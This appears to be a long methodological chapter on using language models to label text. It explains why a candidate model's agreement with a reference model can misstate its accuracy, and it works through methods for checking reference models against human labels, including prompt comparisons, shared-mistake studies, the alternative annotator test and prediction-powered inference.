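In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of marking the exact words that were wrong in a machine-written text, such as a weather report that contradicted the forecast data, and naming the type of error. They marked up 84 texts themselves and used them to compare prompts. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's marks that are right with the share of true errors it finds. Marks that partly overlapped with theirs earned partial credit.

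| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, F1 | DeepSeek-R1 70B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full guidelines, with a reason for each mark | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The same plus five demonstrations | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| The same plus chain-of-thought | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Without the detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Without the reasons | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Demonstrations helped Llama but hurt DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Chain-of-thought cut Llama's score by more than half because the model marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4. Kasner and colleagues found that it left errors unmarked when its reasoning produced an argument against marking them. Removing the detailed guidelines was the only change that clearly hurt both models, which suggests that writing good instructions is a better use of time than looking for a clever prompt format.

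They then used the first prompt for every model and all three tasks. This was a reasonable compromise, but it gave up the gain that demonstrations had brought Llama. They also applied the prompt to translation errors and propaganda after testing their choice only on texts written from data.

*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It tested six open-weight models, with 20 to 72 billion parameters, on four kinds of political text. The models rated speakers' approval in EU Council debates, judged whether European Parliament speeches made climate change seem near or distant, labelled economic news as positive or negative, and sorted New Zealand parliamentary speeches into eight topics. The human labels came from one trained coder for two of the tasks, three coders for the climate task, and at least seven crowd workers per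 article for the news. For the climate task, the models got the same instructions and examples as the human coders.

Averaged over the four tasks, including examples in the prompt raised F1 by about 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. It lowered F1 by about 0.04 for OpenAI's GPT OSS and 0.03 for Qwen 3, which had been the two best models without examples, and made little difference to Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The largest gain was on the climate task, where DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.39 to 0.68. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because two of the task's three questions apply to only about 112 and 45 of its 1,037 sentences.

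To test chain-of-thought prompting, McLaren and colleagues added an opening that led the model to think through the text step by step. They left the demonstrations in, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added wording. Llama 3.1's score on the climate task rose from 0.57 to 0.64, while DeepSeek-R1's score on the economic news fell from 0.71 to 0.47. The common advice to tell the model that it is an expert, in this case a political scientist, lowered Llama's climate score from 0.57 to 0.23. Averaged over the models, both additions had an effect close to zero.

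### Models trained to reason

Models trained to reason at length might seem to need less help from the prompt. They already work through a problem before answering, so telling them to think step by step should be redundant. Demonstrations might even reduce their performance, and Kasner's team notes that DeepSeek warns of this for R1.

The results so far don't support a general rule. Three of the six models that McLaren's team tested had this training: Qwen 3, GPT OSS and DeepSeek-R1. Chain-of-thought instructions made little difference to Qwen 3's scores, improved those of GPT OSS modestly and lowered those of DeepSeek-R1. Demonstrations hurt the first two and helped DeepSeek-R1, but they hurt the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in Kasner's study. This difference is probably due to the task. The examples for the climate task clarified a sequence of nested questions, whereas five texts with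 marked errors may not help much in locating the errors in a sixth.

All three reasoning models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. A team using a current model should test its prompts on that model.

### Choosing a prompt

If no type of prompt is reliably best, researchers have to try several on their own task and compare the results with human labels. McLaren's team recommends first running a few models that fit the budget zero-shot on a few hundred human-labelled texts and picking the best. Researchers would then try demonstrations on that model, and other prompt styles only if its performance is still unsatisfactory.

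Choosing the model before the prompt saves work but can miss the best combination. In the team's own results, the two models that did best without demonstrations got worse with them, while a weaker one improved. Testing three models with three prompts on 300 items takes only 2,700 labels, so trying every combination is practical.

A better procedure would be:

1. Choose the measure first, according to how the labels will be used. A ranking needs rank correlation, and a count of each label needs the right label frequencies as well as good agreement.
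2. Divide the human-labelled items into three parts, keeping all items from one topic or post together. Take demonstrations from the first part, compare prompts on the second (the development items) and leave the third untouched.
3. Include a plain zero-shot prompt with the same instructions that the human annotators received.
4. Count how often each prompt produces each label. OLMo 2 7B's few-shot prompt for arguments, which produced B on about nine pairs in ten, would fail here without any agreement score.
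5. Pick the prompt that agrees best with the human labels on the development items. If the leaders are too close to separate, take the simplest.
6. Score that prompt once on the untouched items and publish that score.
7. Report every prompt tried, with its development score and the way the team chose its demonstrations.

A few hundred items are enough to find large differences but not small ones. Suppose two prompts give different labels on 16 percent of items, as Llama's zero-shot and few-shot prompts did. On 300 items they would disagree about 47 times, and one prompt would need to match the human label in about 14 more of those cases than the other, a gap of nearly five percentage points, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting the 0.6-point gap between Llama's few-shot and zero-shot prompts would take roughly 15,000 pairs, more than the argument dataset contains. For a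 difference that small, the cost of running each prompt is a better basis for choosing between them.

The untouched items guard against choosing a prompt that scored best by chance, as they do when a team chooses a reference model. Reporting the losing prompts also matters, because a study's conclusion can depend on how its prompt is worded. McLaren and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that rewording a prompt can make almost any hypothesis statistically significant. A reader who sees all the prompts can ask whether the conclusion would hold with the second-best one. Using the human annotators' instructions unchanged avoids most of this problem, because there is nothing to tune.

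A team that wants correct labels should choose its prompt using the development items, not agreement with the reference model, because a prompt can gain agreement by copying the reference's mistakes. Agreement suits a team that only wants a cheap copy of the reference.

For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum and had a language model classify the accompanying comments as certain or uncertain. Some of their 2,159 participants then saw what share of commenters on each side had been certain. Among those who saw only these shares, 10.6 percent of judgments weakened, meaning the participant changed sides or lost confidence, compared with 5.3 percent in the control group. A prompt that made the model call too many comments certain would have misinformed these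 participants about how certain other people were, however well the labels matched another model's.

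## Why high agreement with the reference can mislead

A candidate can match its reference model on most items and still disagree with people on about half. In the argument study by Ocampo and colleagues, few-shot Qwen2.5 7B matched few-shot Llama 3.3 70B on 71.64 percent of pairs but matched the crowd on only 49.57 percent. Llama matched the crowd on only 52.93 percent, so a model that copied every Llama label would have matched the crowd no more often than that.

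### What the two percentages allow

Call the candidate's agreement with the reference $a$ and the reference's agreement with people $h$. The candidate's agreement with people, $x$, has to lie between two limits:

$\max(0,\ a+h-1) \ \le\ x \ \le\ 1-|a-h|$

The lower limit comes from items on which the candidate, the reference and people all give the same label. The candidate disagrees with the reference on a share $1-a$ of items, and people disagree with it on a share $1-h$. Even if these disagreements never fall on the same item, all three still agree on the remaining share, $a+h-1$.

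The upper limit comes from items on which either the candidate or people, but not both, depart from the reference. The candidate and people disagree on these items, because one gives the reference's answer and the other doesn't. They depart from the reference at rates that differ by $|a-h|$, so they must disagree on at least that fraction of items.

For Qwen, the lower limit is 0.7164 + 0.5293 − 1 = 0.25 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. So although Qwen matches Llama on 72 percent of pairs, it could match the crowd on anywhere from 25 to 81 percent. Random answers would match the crowd on about 33 percent.

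When $a$ and $h$ add up to at least 100 percent, a quicker way to get the range is to take the smaller of the two, plus or minus the difference between the larger and 100 percent. For Qwen, that is 53 ± 28 percent. A higher agreement score would narrow this range around 53 percent, not 100. If Llama had matched people on 95 percent of pairs, the same score of 72 percent would have been a decent estimate of Qwen's agreement with people, which would have been between 67 and 77 percent.

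The three published percentages also imply that when Qwen and Llama agreed, the crowd agreed with them between 52 and 69 percent of the time. If disagreements are spread across A, B and Tie roughly in proportion to each annotator's label counts, the figure is about 56 percent, barely above the 53 percent for Llama alone. On this estimate, Qwen's agreement with one of Llama's labels is almost no reason to trust that label more. Anyone can calculate the exact figure because the labels are public.

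Most candidates in this study rank in roughly the same order whether they are scored against Llama or against the crowd, with some large exceptions. With zero-shot prompting, Mixtral 8×22B's ranking of the arguments correlated more strongly with Llama's than Command R 7B's did (0.55 versus 0.45), but less strongly with the crowd's (0.23 versus 0.36). A team without human labels that chose between the two by agreement with Llama would have picked Mixtral, the much larger model, and got the worse ranking.

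### A better candidate can get a lower score

Suppose the reference is right on 80 of 100 items that have known answers. The table compares two invented candidates.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, like the reference | 77 | 80 |
| Wrong where the reference is right | 3 | 0 |
| Repeats the reference's mistake | 20 | 10 |
| Corrects the reference's mistake | 0 | 10 |
| **Agreement with the reference** | **97** | **90** |
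| **Accuracy** | **77** | **90** |

Candidate 1 has the higher agreement score and is much less accurate. Agreement and accuracy both count the items that the candidate and the reference get right. Agreement then adds the mistakes they share, while accuracy adds the mistakes the candidate corrects. This gives

agreement − accuracy = shared mistakes − corrections

A perfect candidate shares no mistakes and corrects all 20, so its agreement score would be 80, below both candidates in the table.

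The same thing would happen in the argument study if we took the crowd's labels as correct. A model that gave the crowd's answer on every pair would score 52.93 percent against Llama's labels, level with zero-shot Llama 3.1 8B and almost 19 points behind few-shot Qwen2.5 7B.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this effect on multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. As in scoring candidates against a reference model, they used one model's answers as the key, scored the other models against it, and compared those scores with the models' true accuracy. Each reference they tried overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of better models. A correct answer was marked wrong whenever the reference had got that question wrong.

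The effect makes weak and strong candidates look more alike than they are. It matters more as candidates improve, because a team that keeps an old reference will eventually test models that are better than that reference.

### How often models make the same mistake

An agreement score overstates accuracy more when the models share more mistakes. Kim's team used answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

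On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random picks. Agreement was above the random level for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM.

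Suppose a reference is right on 80 percent of questions, and two candidates are right on 70 and 90 percent. The weaker candidate and the reference are both wrong on 15 percent of questions, and the stronger candidate and the reference are both wrong on 8 percent. If a candidate and the reference give the same answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the weaker candidate agrees with the reference on 74 percent of questions and the stronger one on 83 percent. The measured gap is about 9 points, although the true gap in accuracy is 20.

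Labelling tasks often have fewer options than multiple-choice exams. If the labels are A, B and Tie, each item has only two wrong labels, so two models that are both wrong will match half the time even if they pick between those labels at random. If the labels are yes and no, two models that are both wrong always match.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In Kim's statistical model of the HELM data, when two average models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 percent. On the Hugging Face data, the rise is smaller, from about 40 to 45 percent. Being from the same company added 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM, so picking a reference from a different company helps a little, but most of the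 overlap remains. Two models can also be near-copies without anyone outside knowing. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim's team knew of no public link between them.

Some of this overlap isn't a flaw in the models. Certain wrong options are more tempting than others, so the overlap expected from random choice is probably too low a baseline. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will also appear to share a mistake. This problem is especially relevant to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly, the kind of question where one would look for errors in the answer key. If the models had picked randomly among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn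 about 23 percent of them. The actual share was spread fairly evenly from 23 percent to 100 percent, where all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also tried a task closer to annotation, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two average models from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret because noise in the human ratings creates some of the correlation. Each deviation is the model's rating minus the same human rating, so one eccentric human rating pushes every model's deviation in the same direction.

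### A measure of shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their raw agreement is a poor guide to whether their mistakes coincide. Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this problem, because its correction for chance takes no account of accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that does:

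$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$

The observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. A model split 51 to 49 between two options therefore counts as close to one split 49 to 51, even though their top answers differ.

The expected agreement, $c_{exp}$, is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. For questions with $k$ options each,

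$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models put on the correct answer. If both averages are 0.8 and there are four options, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.65. Two such models with an observed agreement of 0.65 have a CAPA of 0, although they agree on almost two questions in three. With an observed agreement of 0.80, their CAPA is 0.42.

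The measure needs correct answers, so a team can't use it on arguments or replies to hate speech without treating some set of human labels as correct.

Goel's team used CAPA to test whether models favour similar models when they act as judges. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, which of 39 models' written answers to exam questions were correct. The same questions also existed in multiple-choice form, so the team knew how accurate each model was. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and this held after the team accounted for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was lowest for Llama 3.3 70B, the reference in the argument study.

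Judging without an answer key, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's answers and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama 51 percent, so the judge overrated both models and ranked them in the wrong order. A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, and where that knowledge is wrong, it will accept wrong answers from a model with the same misconception.

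These results are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that to prove similarity causes the higher marks, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. This agrees with Kim's result and makes agreement scores harder to compare over time. If newer candidates agree more with a new reference, part of the increase may come from shared mistakes.

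Using a majority vote of several models as the reference doesn't remove shared mistakes either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If the models' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each only 70 percent accurate would have been right about 95 percent of the time. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but nobody could tell which one was right without an answer key.

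### Models agree with each other more than with experts

Judgments of quality, unlike exam questions, usually have no known answers. The most direct evidence on such judgments comes from Alali and colleagues, who compared OLMo 2 32B's judgments of counterspeech with those of eleven other models and with the experts' ratings. The table shows kappa averaged over all prompts and qualities. The last column shows how often another model agreed with OLMo more than the experts did.

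| Task | OLMo and other models | OLMo and experts | Other model agreed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, same post | 0.390 | 0.107 | 109 of 132 |
| Pairs, different posts | 0.207 | 0.051 | 94 of 132 |
| Ratings | 0.118 | 0.056 | 50 of 124 |

The average for other models includes several that gave nearly every item the same label. For the three large models alone, kappa with OLMo on same-post pairs averages 0.55.

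The gap between the models' agreement with each other and with the experts is widest on suitableness. On same-post pairs, OLMo and Qwen2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.746 with the chain-of-thought prompt, while OLMo's kappa with the experts was −0.007. On ratings, the two models reached 0.633 with few-shot prompting, compared with −0.015 with the experts. Judged only against OLMo's labels, Qwen would look excellent at identifying which replies are ready to post, but by the experts' ratings, neither model can do this.

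One explanation is that the models share a bias. They were trained on overlapping text and may have learned to favor the same kind of reply, perhaps a polite and fluent one, while the experts were looking for something else. The models were also given an identically worded prompt, so they would tend to resolve its ambiguities the same way.

Noisy expert labels could produce a similar gap, because they would lower the models' agreement with the experts but not with each other. We can work out how noisy the labels would have to be. Assume that each annotator gives the true label for some share of pairs and otherwise answers at random in its usual proportions. The kappa between any two annotators is then the product of their two shares. For coherence with the zero-shot prompt, kappa was 0.764 between OLMo and Llama 3.3 70B, 0.214 between OLMo and the experts, and 0.181 between Llama and the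 experts. The experts' share would then be

$\sqrt{\frac{0.214 \times 0.181}{0.764}} = 0.23$

The experts would have given the true label on about 23 percent of pairs and answered at random on the rest. A second, equally noisy panel would agree with the first at a kappa of only 0.05.

That seems too low for trained experts whose ratings of model-written replies had reached an alpha of 0.681. The comparison isn't exact, because the human-written replies cluster at the low end of the coherence scale, which makes it harder for experts to agree on them, and because the pair labels come from ratings. Still, noise alone would have to be extreme to explain the gap.

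Noise also can't explain correlations well below zero. When Qwen2.5 72B rated suitableness with a zero-shot prompt, its rank correlation with the experts was −0.27, far outside what random ratings would produce with nearly 1,400 replies. It tended to give higher ratings to replies that the experts rated lower. Most other models' correlations on suitableness were much closer to zero, so this is evidence that this model differs systematically from the experts, not that all models do.

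Converting the experts' ratings into pair labels also affects agreement. Two replies rated 2 for coherence became a Tie even if an expert comparing them would have clearly preferred one, so a model that compared them directly and chose one would count as disagreeing. Qwen2.5 72B agreed better with the experts on coherence when the team converted the model's own ratings in the same way.

That accounts for part of the gap, but some of it remains when models and experts do the same task. Seven of the eleven other models varied their coherence ratings under the zero-shot prompt, and their average kappa with OLMo was 0.31, compared with 0.14 between OLMo and the experts. The overall averages for ratings are closer largely because the other four models gave constant ratings.

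Shared bias therefore probably explains much of the gap, particularly for suitableness, but these data aren't enough to determine exactly how much each of the three causes contributes. Direct comparisons by two or more experts would help, because they would measure the noise and remove the conversion from ratings.

An overall figure for the reference's agreement with experts can also hide differences between groups of items. On pairs of replies to different posts, OLMo's zero-shot kappa with the experts for aggressiveness was 0.195 when the hate speech targeted women and 0.041 when it targeted Muslims. For suitableness, kappa was lower for women (−0.090) than for Muslims (0.057). Alali's team warns against reading these differences as systematic bias, and agreement wasn't consistently lower for any one group. But a team that studies replies to one kind of hate speech can't assume that the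 overall figure applies to those replies.

The team suggests that people could do less work by reviewing only the items on which models disagree. This would work only if models tend to be right when they agree. On suitableness, two models agree with each other at a kappa of 0.746, so most pairs would go unreviewed, although neither model matches the experts better than chance. In the argument study, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama agreed on 72 percent of pairs, and the crowd disagreed with them on 31 to 48 percent of those.

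### Rare labels

When a label is rare, even a very accurate reference can make a perfect candidate look poor. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments contain a threat, and the reference finds all 200 but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,800, which is 196 comments. A perfect candidate flags only the 200 real threats, so it appears to miss 196 of the reference's 396.

The candidate agrees with the reference on 98 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.66, but it finds only 200 of the 396 items that the reference labels as threats, or 51 percent. The candidate misses no real threats, but anyone who trusted the reference would conclude that it misses about half of them.

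A worse candidate can look better. If a candidate found the 200 threats and repeated half of the reference's false alarms, it would appear to find 298 of 396 threats, or 75 percent, although a third of its flags would be wrong.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of items are truly positive, and the reference flags a share $s$ of the positives and a share $f$ of the negatives, a perfect candidate will appear to find

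$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$

of the positives. For a perfect candidate to appear to find 95 percent of the threats in this example, the reference could wrongly flag only about one harmless comment in a thousand.

*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem for radiology. Researchers in that field use language models to extract diagnoses from written reports, then test image-reading software against those labels. The study created 10,000 artificial cases and varied both the disease rate and the accuracy of the labels. When 10 percent of patients had the disease and the labels wrongly marked 10 percent of healthy patients as ill, perfect software appeared to find only about 53 percent of cases. (The abstract gives the error rate as 5 percent, but the results section gives 10 percent, and the formula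 yields 69 percent of cases at a 5 percent error rate.) When 30 percent of patients had the disease, the figure was at least 79 percent, even with the least accurate labels in the simulation.

The problem reverses when a label is very common. When 90 percent of patients were ill and the reference labels missed 10 percent of those patients, perfect software appeared to recognise only 53 percent of healthy patients.

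In its repeated random trials, the team assumed that the software and the language model made mistakes independently. Under that assumption, imperfect labels usually make good software look worse than it is. Shared mistakes make software look better, as with the candidate that repeats half of the false alarms. Without human labels, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

Real records show the same distortion. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compares hospital records of diabetes in pregnancy with validated diagnoses. The records wrongly listed the condition for only 2.3 percent of women without it, but so many women did not have it that these errors made up 771 of the 4,159 recorded cases, or 18.5 percent. A model that identified exactly the true cases would therefore appear to miss nearly a fifth of the recorded ones. Correcting the test labels raised one of a prediction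 model's main scores, though its performance hardly changed when the training labels were corrected.

Some annotation tasks have labels this rare. In the medical answers discussed earlier, Olmo would appear to find only about a third of the suggested resources if Qwen were the reference. That could mean that Olmo misses most of them, or that most of Qwen's positive labels are false alarms.

### Circular tests

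A reference always scores 100 percent against its own labels, so that score is not evidence of accuracy. The same circularity can be harder to spot when the reference is built into the system under test.

Testing a search engine, for example, requires a set of queries and labels saying which documents are relevant to each. If a language model supplies those labels and the search engine uses the same model to rank documents, the engine will get a near-perfect score, because the test compares the model's judgments with themselves. A rival engine that finds a useful document the model wrongly labeled irrelevant will lose points. Adding more queries won't help, since the same model will label those too.

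A team might train a small model on a large model's labels and then score it against the same large model. This is a fair test of how well the small model copies the large one, but it can't reveal mistakes that the small model learned from those labels. Essential AI instead trained its web-page labeller on Qwen's labels and scored it against models from two other companies. Kim's results suggest that this removes only part of the problem, because models from different companies also share many mistakes.

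Mistakes can carry over from one reference to the next. If a team replaces its reference with the candidate that agreed with it most, it favours candidates that repeat the old reference's mistakes over those that correct them.

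## Testing the reference model against human judgment

A few hundred human labels are enough to check whether a reference model judges about as well as a person. The same labels also make it possible to estimate a candidate's agreement with people from its agreement with the reference. The labelled items should be a random sample, because hand-picked examples are often clearer than the rest of the data.

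### Could the reference replace one of the annotators?

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, in which at least three people label the same items. The test compares the model with each person in turn, using the other people's labels as the standard.

Suppose three people answer A, A and Tie for the two bus-fare arguments, and the reference model answers A. When the model is compared with the person who answered Tie, the other two people's answers are both A. The model matches both and the person matches neither, so the model wins this item. When the model is compared with one of the people who answered A, the other two answers are A and Tie. The model and the person each match one, so the item is a draw.

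The full procedure is:

1. Set one person aside and score every item as a win for the model, a win for the person, or a draw. For ratings, the winner is whichever of the two is closer to the other people's ratings.
2. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Draws count towards both figures.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's figure, because a model costs less than a person. Then use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the model's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
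4. Repeat this for each person, and tighten the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.
5. Count the people for whom the model came out ahead. It passes if they make up at least half the group.

Calderon's team recommends an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained non-experts such as students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The choice of ε can decide the result. If the model wins 15 of 100 items, the person wins 25, and 60 are draws, then the model did at least as well on 75 percent of items and the person on 85 percent. With an ε of 0.2, the model has to score above 65 percent. It does, but the p-value is about 0.06. With three annotators, the corrected p-value threshold for beating two of them is about 0.018, so the model fails if the other comparisons look the same.

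With 200 items in the same proportions, the p-value falls to about 0.01 and the model passes. With an ε of 0.1, the model has to beat 75 percent, but it scores exactly 75 percent, so more items wouldn't help. In the team's experiments, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3, so researchers should fix ε before they see any results.

The t-test needs at least 30 items. Calderon's team found that 50 to 100 were usually enough with an ε of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an ε of 0.1. On some tasks the models failed no matter how many items people labelled.

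The team tested two small open-weight models from 2024. The table shows the share of annotators each one beat with a zero-shot prompt, and includes OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison. A model passes if its share is 0.50 or more.

| Task | Annotators | ε | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
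| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Framing of climate news | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

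Llama passed the test on three of the eight tasks and Mistral on one. Today's open-weight models are much stronger, so these results are little evidence about them. No model passed on the task most like comparing arguments, which was choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, with ties allowed. Each expert had labelled only about 82 of those items, so a model would have had to be nearly as good as the experts to pass.

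A useless model can pass the test when one label dominates. In the summary data, 89 percent of the human scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5, so an annotator that always answered 5 would win or draw on at least 89 percent of items. Mistral passed the test on this one aspect, and it was the only model whose scores were as lopsided as the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that the rare labels count as much as the common one.

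Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, because a model doesn't have to be good to match the group better than they do. The team therefore asks researchers to publish how well their annotators agreed, and to use an ε of 0.1 or less when agreement is low.

Passing the test shows that a model can stand in for one annotator, after an allowance, ε, for the model's price. A reference model needs to do more, because one annotator, or a model only as good as one, would be a poor standard for scoring everyone else. Setting ε to 0 suits the test to this role better, because the model then has to do better than individual annotators.

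The crowd's labels from the argument study are unsuitable for the test because only one worker judged each pair. A new sample would require little labeling. Five pairs from each of the 20 topics, with no argument appearing twice, would make 100 independent pairs, so three people would make 300 judgments for each quality. If only one expert is available, a variant of the test has non-experts label the same items and checks whether the model or the non-experts match the expert more often.

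### Correcting the candidate's score

Suppose a candidate matches the reference on 80 percent of 20,000 pairs, and people label a random 300 of those pairs. On these 300, the candidate matches the reference on 81 percent and the people on 68 percent. Agreement with the reference is therefore 13 percentage points higher than agreement with people in the sample, so the corrected estimate of agreement with people on all 20,000 pairs is 80 − 13 = 67 percent.

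Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out the general method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. In symbols, let $Z_i$ be 1 if the candidate matches the reference on item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if it matches the human label and 0 otherwise. With $N$ items in all and $n$ in the human sample,

$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (Y_i - Z_i)$

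The human sample alone would have given 68 percent. The reference model changes that estimate by only one point, because the two models agreed on 81 percent of the sample and 80 percent of the full data, which shows that the sample was slightly easier for the candidate. Nearly all the information about correctness comes from the human labels, however many items the reference has labelled.

The reference can make the estimate more precise, however. The standard error is

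$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_Z^2}{N} + \frac{s_{Y-Z}^2}{n}}$

where $s_Z^2$ is the variance of the matches with the reference, and $s_{Y-Z}^2$ is the variance of the correction from item to item. With 20,000 items the first term is tiny. The second depends on how often the two kinds of match coincide, which the table shows for the invented sample.

| | Candidate matches people | Candidate doesn't match people | Total |
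|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate matches reference | 198 | 45 | 243 |
| Candidate doesn't match reference | 6 | 51 | 57 |
| Total | 204 | 96 | 300 |

The correction is −1 on 45 items, +1 on 6 items, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 51/300 − 0.13² = 0.153, so the standard error is 2.3 percentage points and the 95 percent interval runs from about 63 to 71 percent. Without the reference, the variance would be 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218 and the standard error 2.7 points. Reaching the same precision without the reference would take about 420 human labels, so using it saves about 120 labels.

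The benefit of using the reference disappears quickly if it predicts human labels poorly. If the totals stay the same but the candidate agrees with the human label and not the reference label on 20 items instead of 6, the standard error rises to 2.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the reference. In this example, the reference stops helping at about 15 such items.

In the argument study, correcting Qwen2.5 7B's agreement with Llama 3.3 70B would probably give a wider interval than using the crowd's labels alone. When the two models agreed, the crowd gave the same label an estimated 56 percent of the time. At that rate, the interval would be about 20 percent wider.

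A later version of the method, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, avoids the loss by giving the reference less weight when it is less informative. The variance then falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $Z$. For Qwen and Llama, the estimated $\rho^2$ is 0.04, so 300 human labels with the reference would give about the same precision as 313 without it. Halving the number of human labels needed would require a correlation of about 0.7.

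Items can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the team knows each item's chance and none is zero. It often makes sense to sample disagreements at a higher rate. If people label 200 of the 4,000 pairs on which the models differ and 100 of the 16,000 on which they agree, each labelled disagreement counts for 20 pairs and each labelled agreement for 160. Labelling only the disagreements wouldn't work, because it would miss the mistakes that the models share. When pairs reuse the same arguments, the confidence interval should come from resampling whole topics, as it does for kappa.

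### When the human labels are wrong

The corrected figure of 67 percent estimates agreement with people, whose errors lower a good candidate's score just as a reference model's errors do.

Some well-known datasets contain many wrong labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for errors in four datasets whose binary labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They combined the answers of four language models, each given four prompts, and found the items on which this ensemble disagreed with the published label. Two authors then judged those items without seeing either label, and settled their own disagreements by discussion. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

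| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with label | Published label wrong | Disagreements that the ensemble got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the ensemble disagreed with a published label, the model and the human annotators were about equally likely to be wrong. Human error was more likely when the ensemble was confident, and above 95 percent confidence, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73 to 83 percent, and a small model the team trained for the task fell from second place to eighth out of nine.

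The experts checked only the items on which the ensemble disagreed with the label. With only two possible labels, each correction could only raise the ensemble's score, and the experts could not find any mistake that the ensemble shared with the original annotators. If such mistakes exist, the error rates in the table are too low, and the models' corrected scores are probably too high. On the dialogue data, the ensemble agreed with the label on 65.6 percent of items. If one in ten of those labels were also wrong, the error rate would be about 28 percent instead of 21. Checking a random 50 or 100 of the agreements would have given a rough estimate of how common these shared mistakes are.

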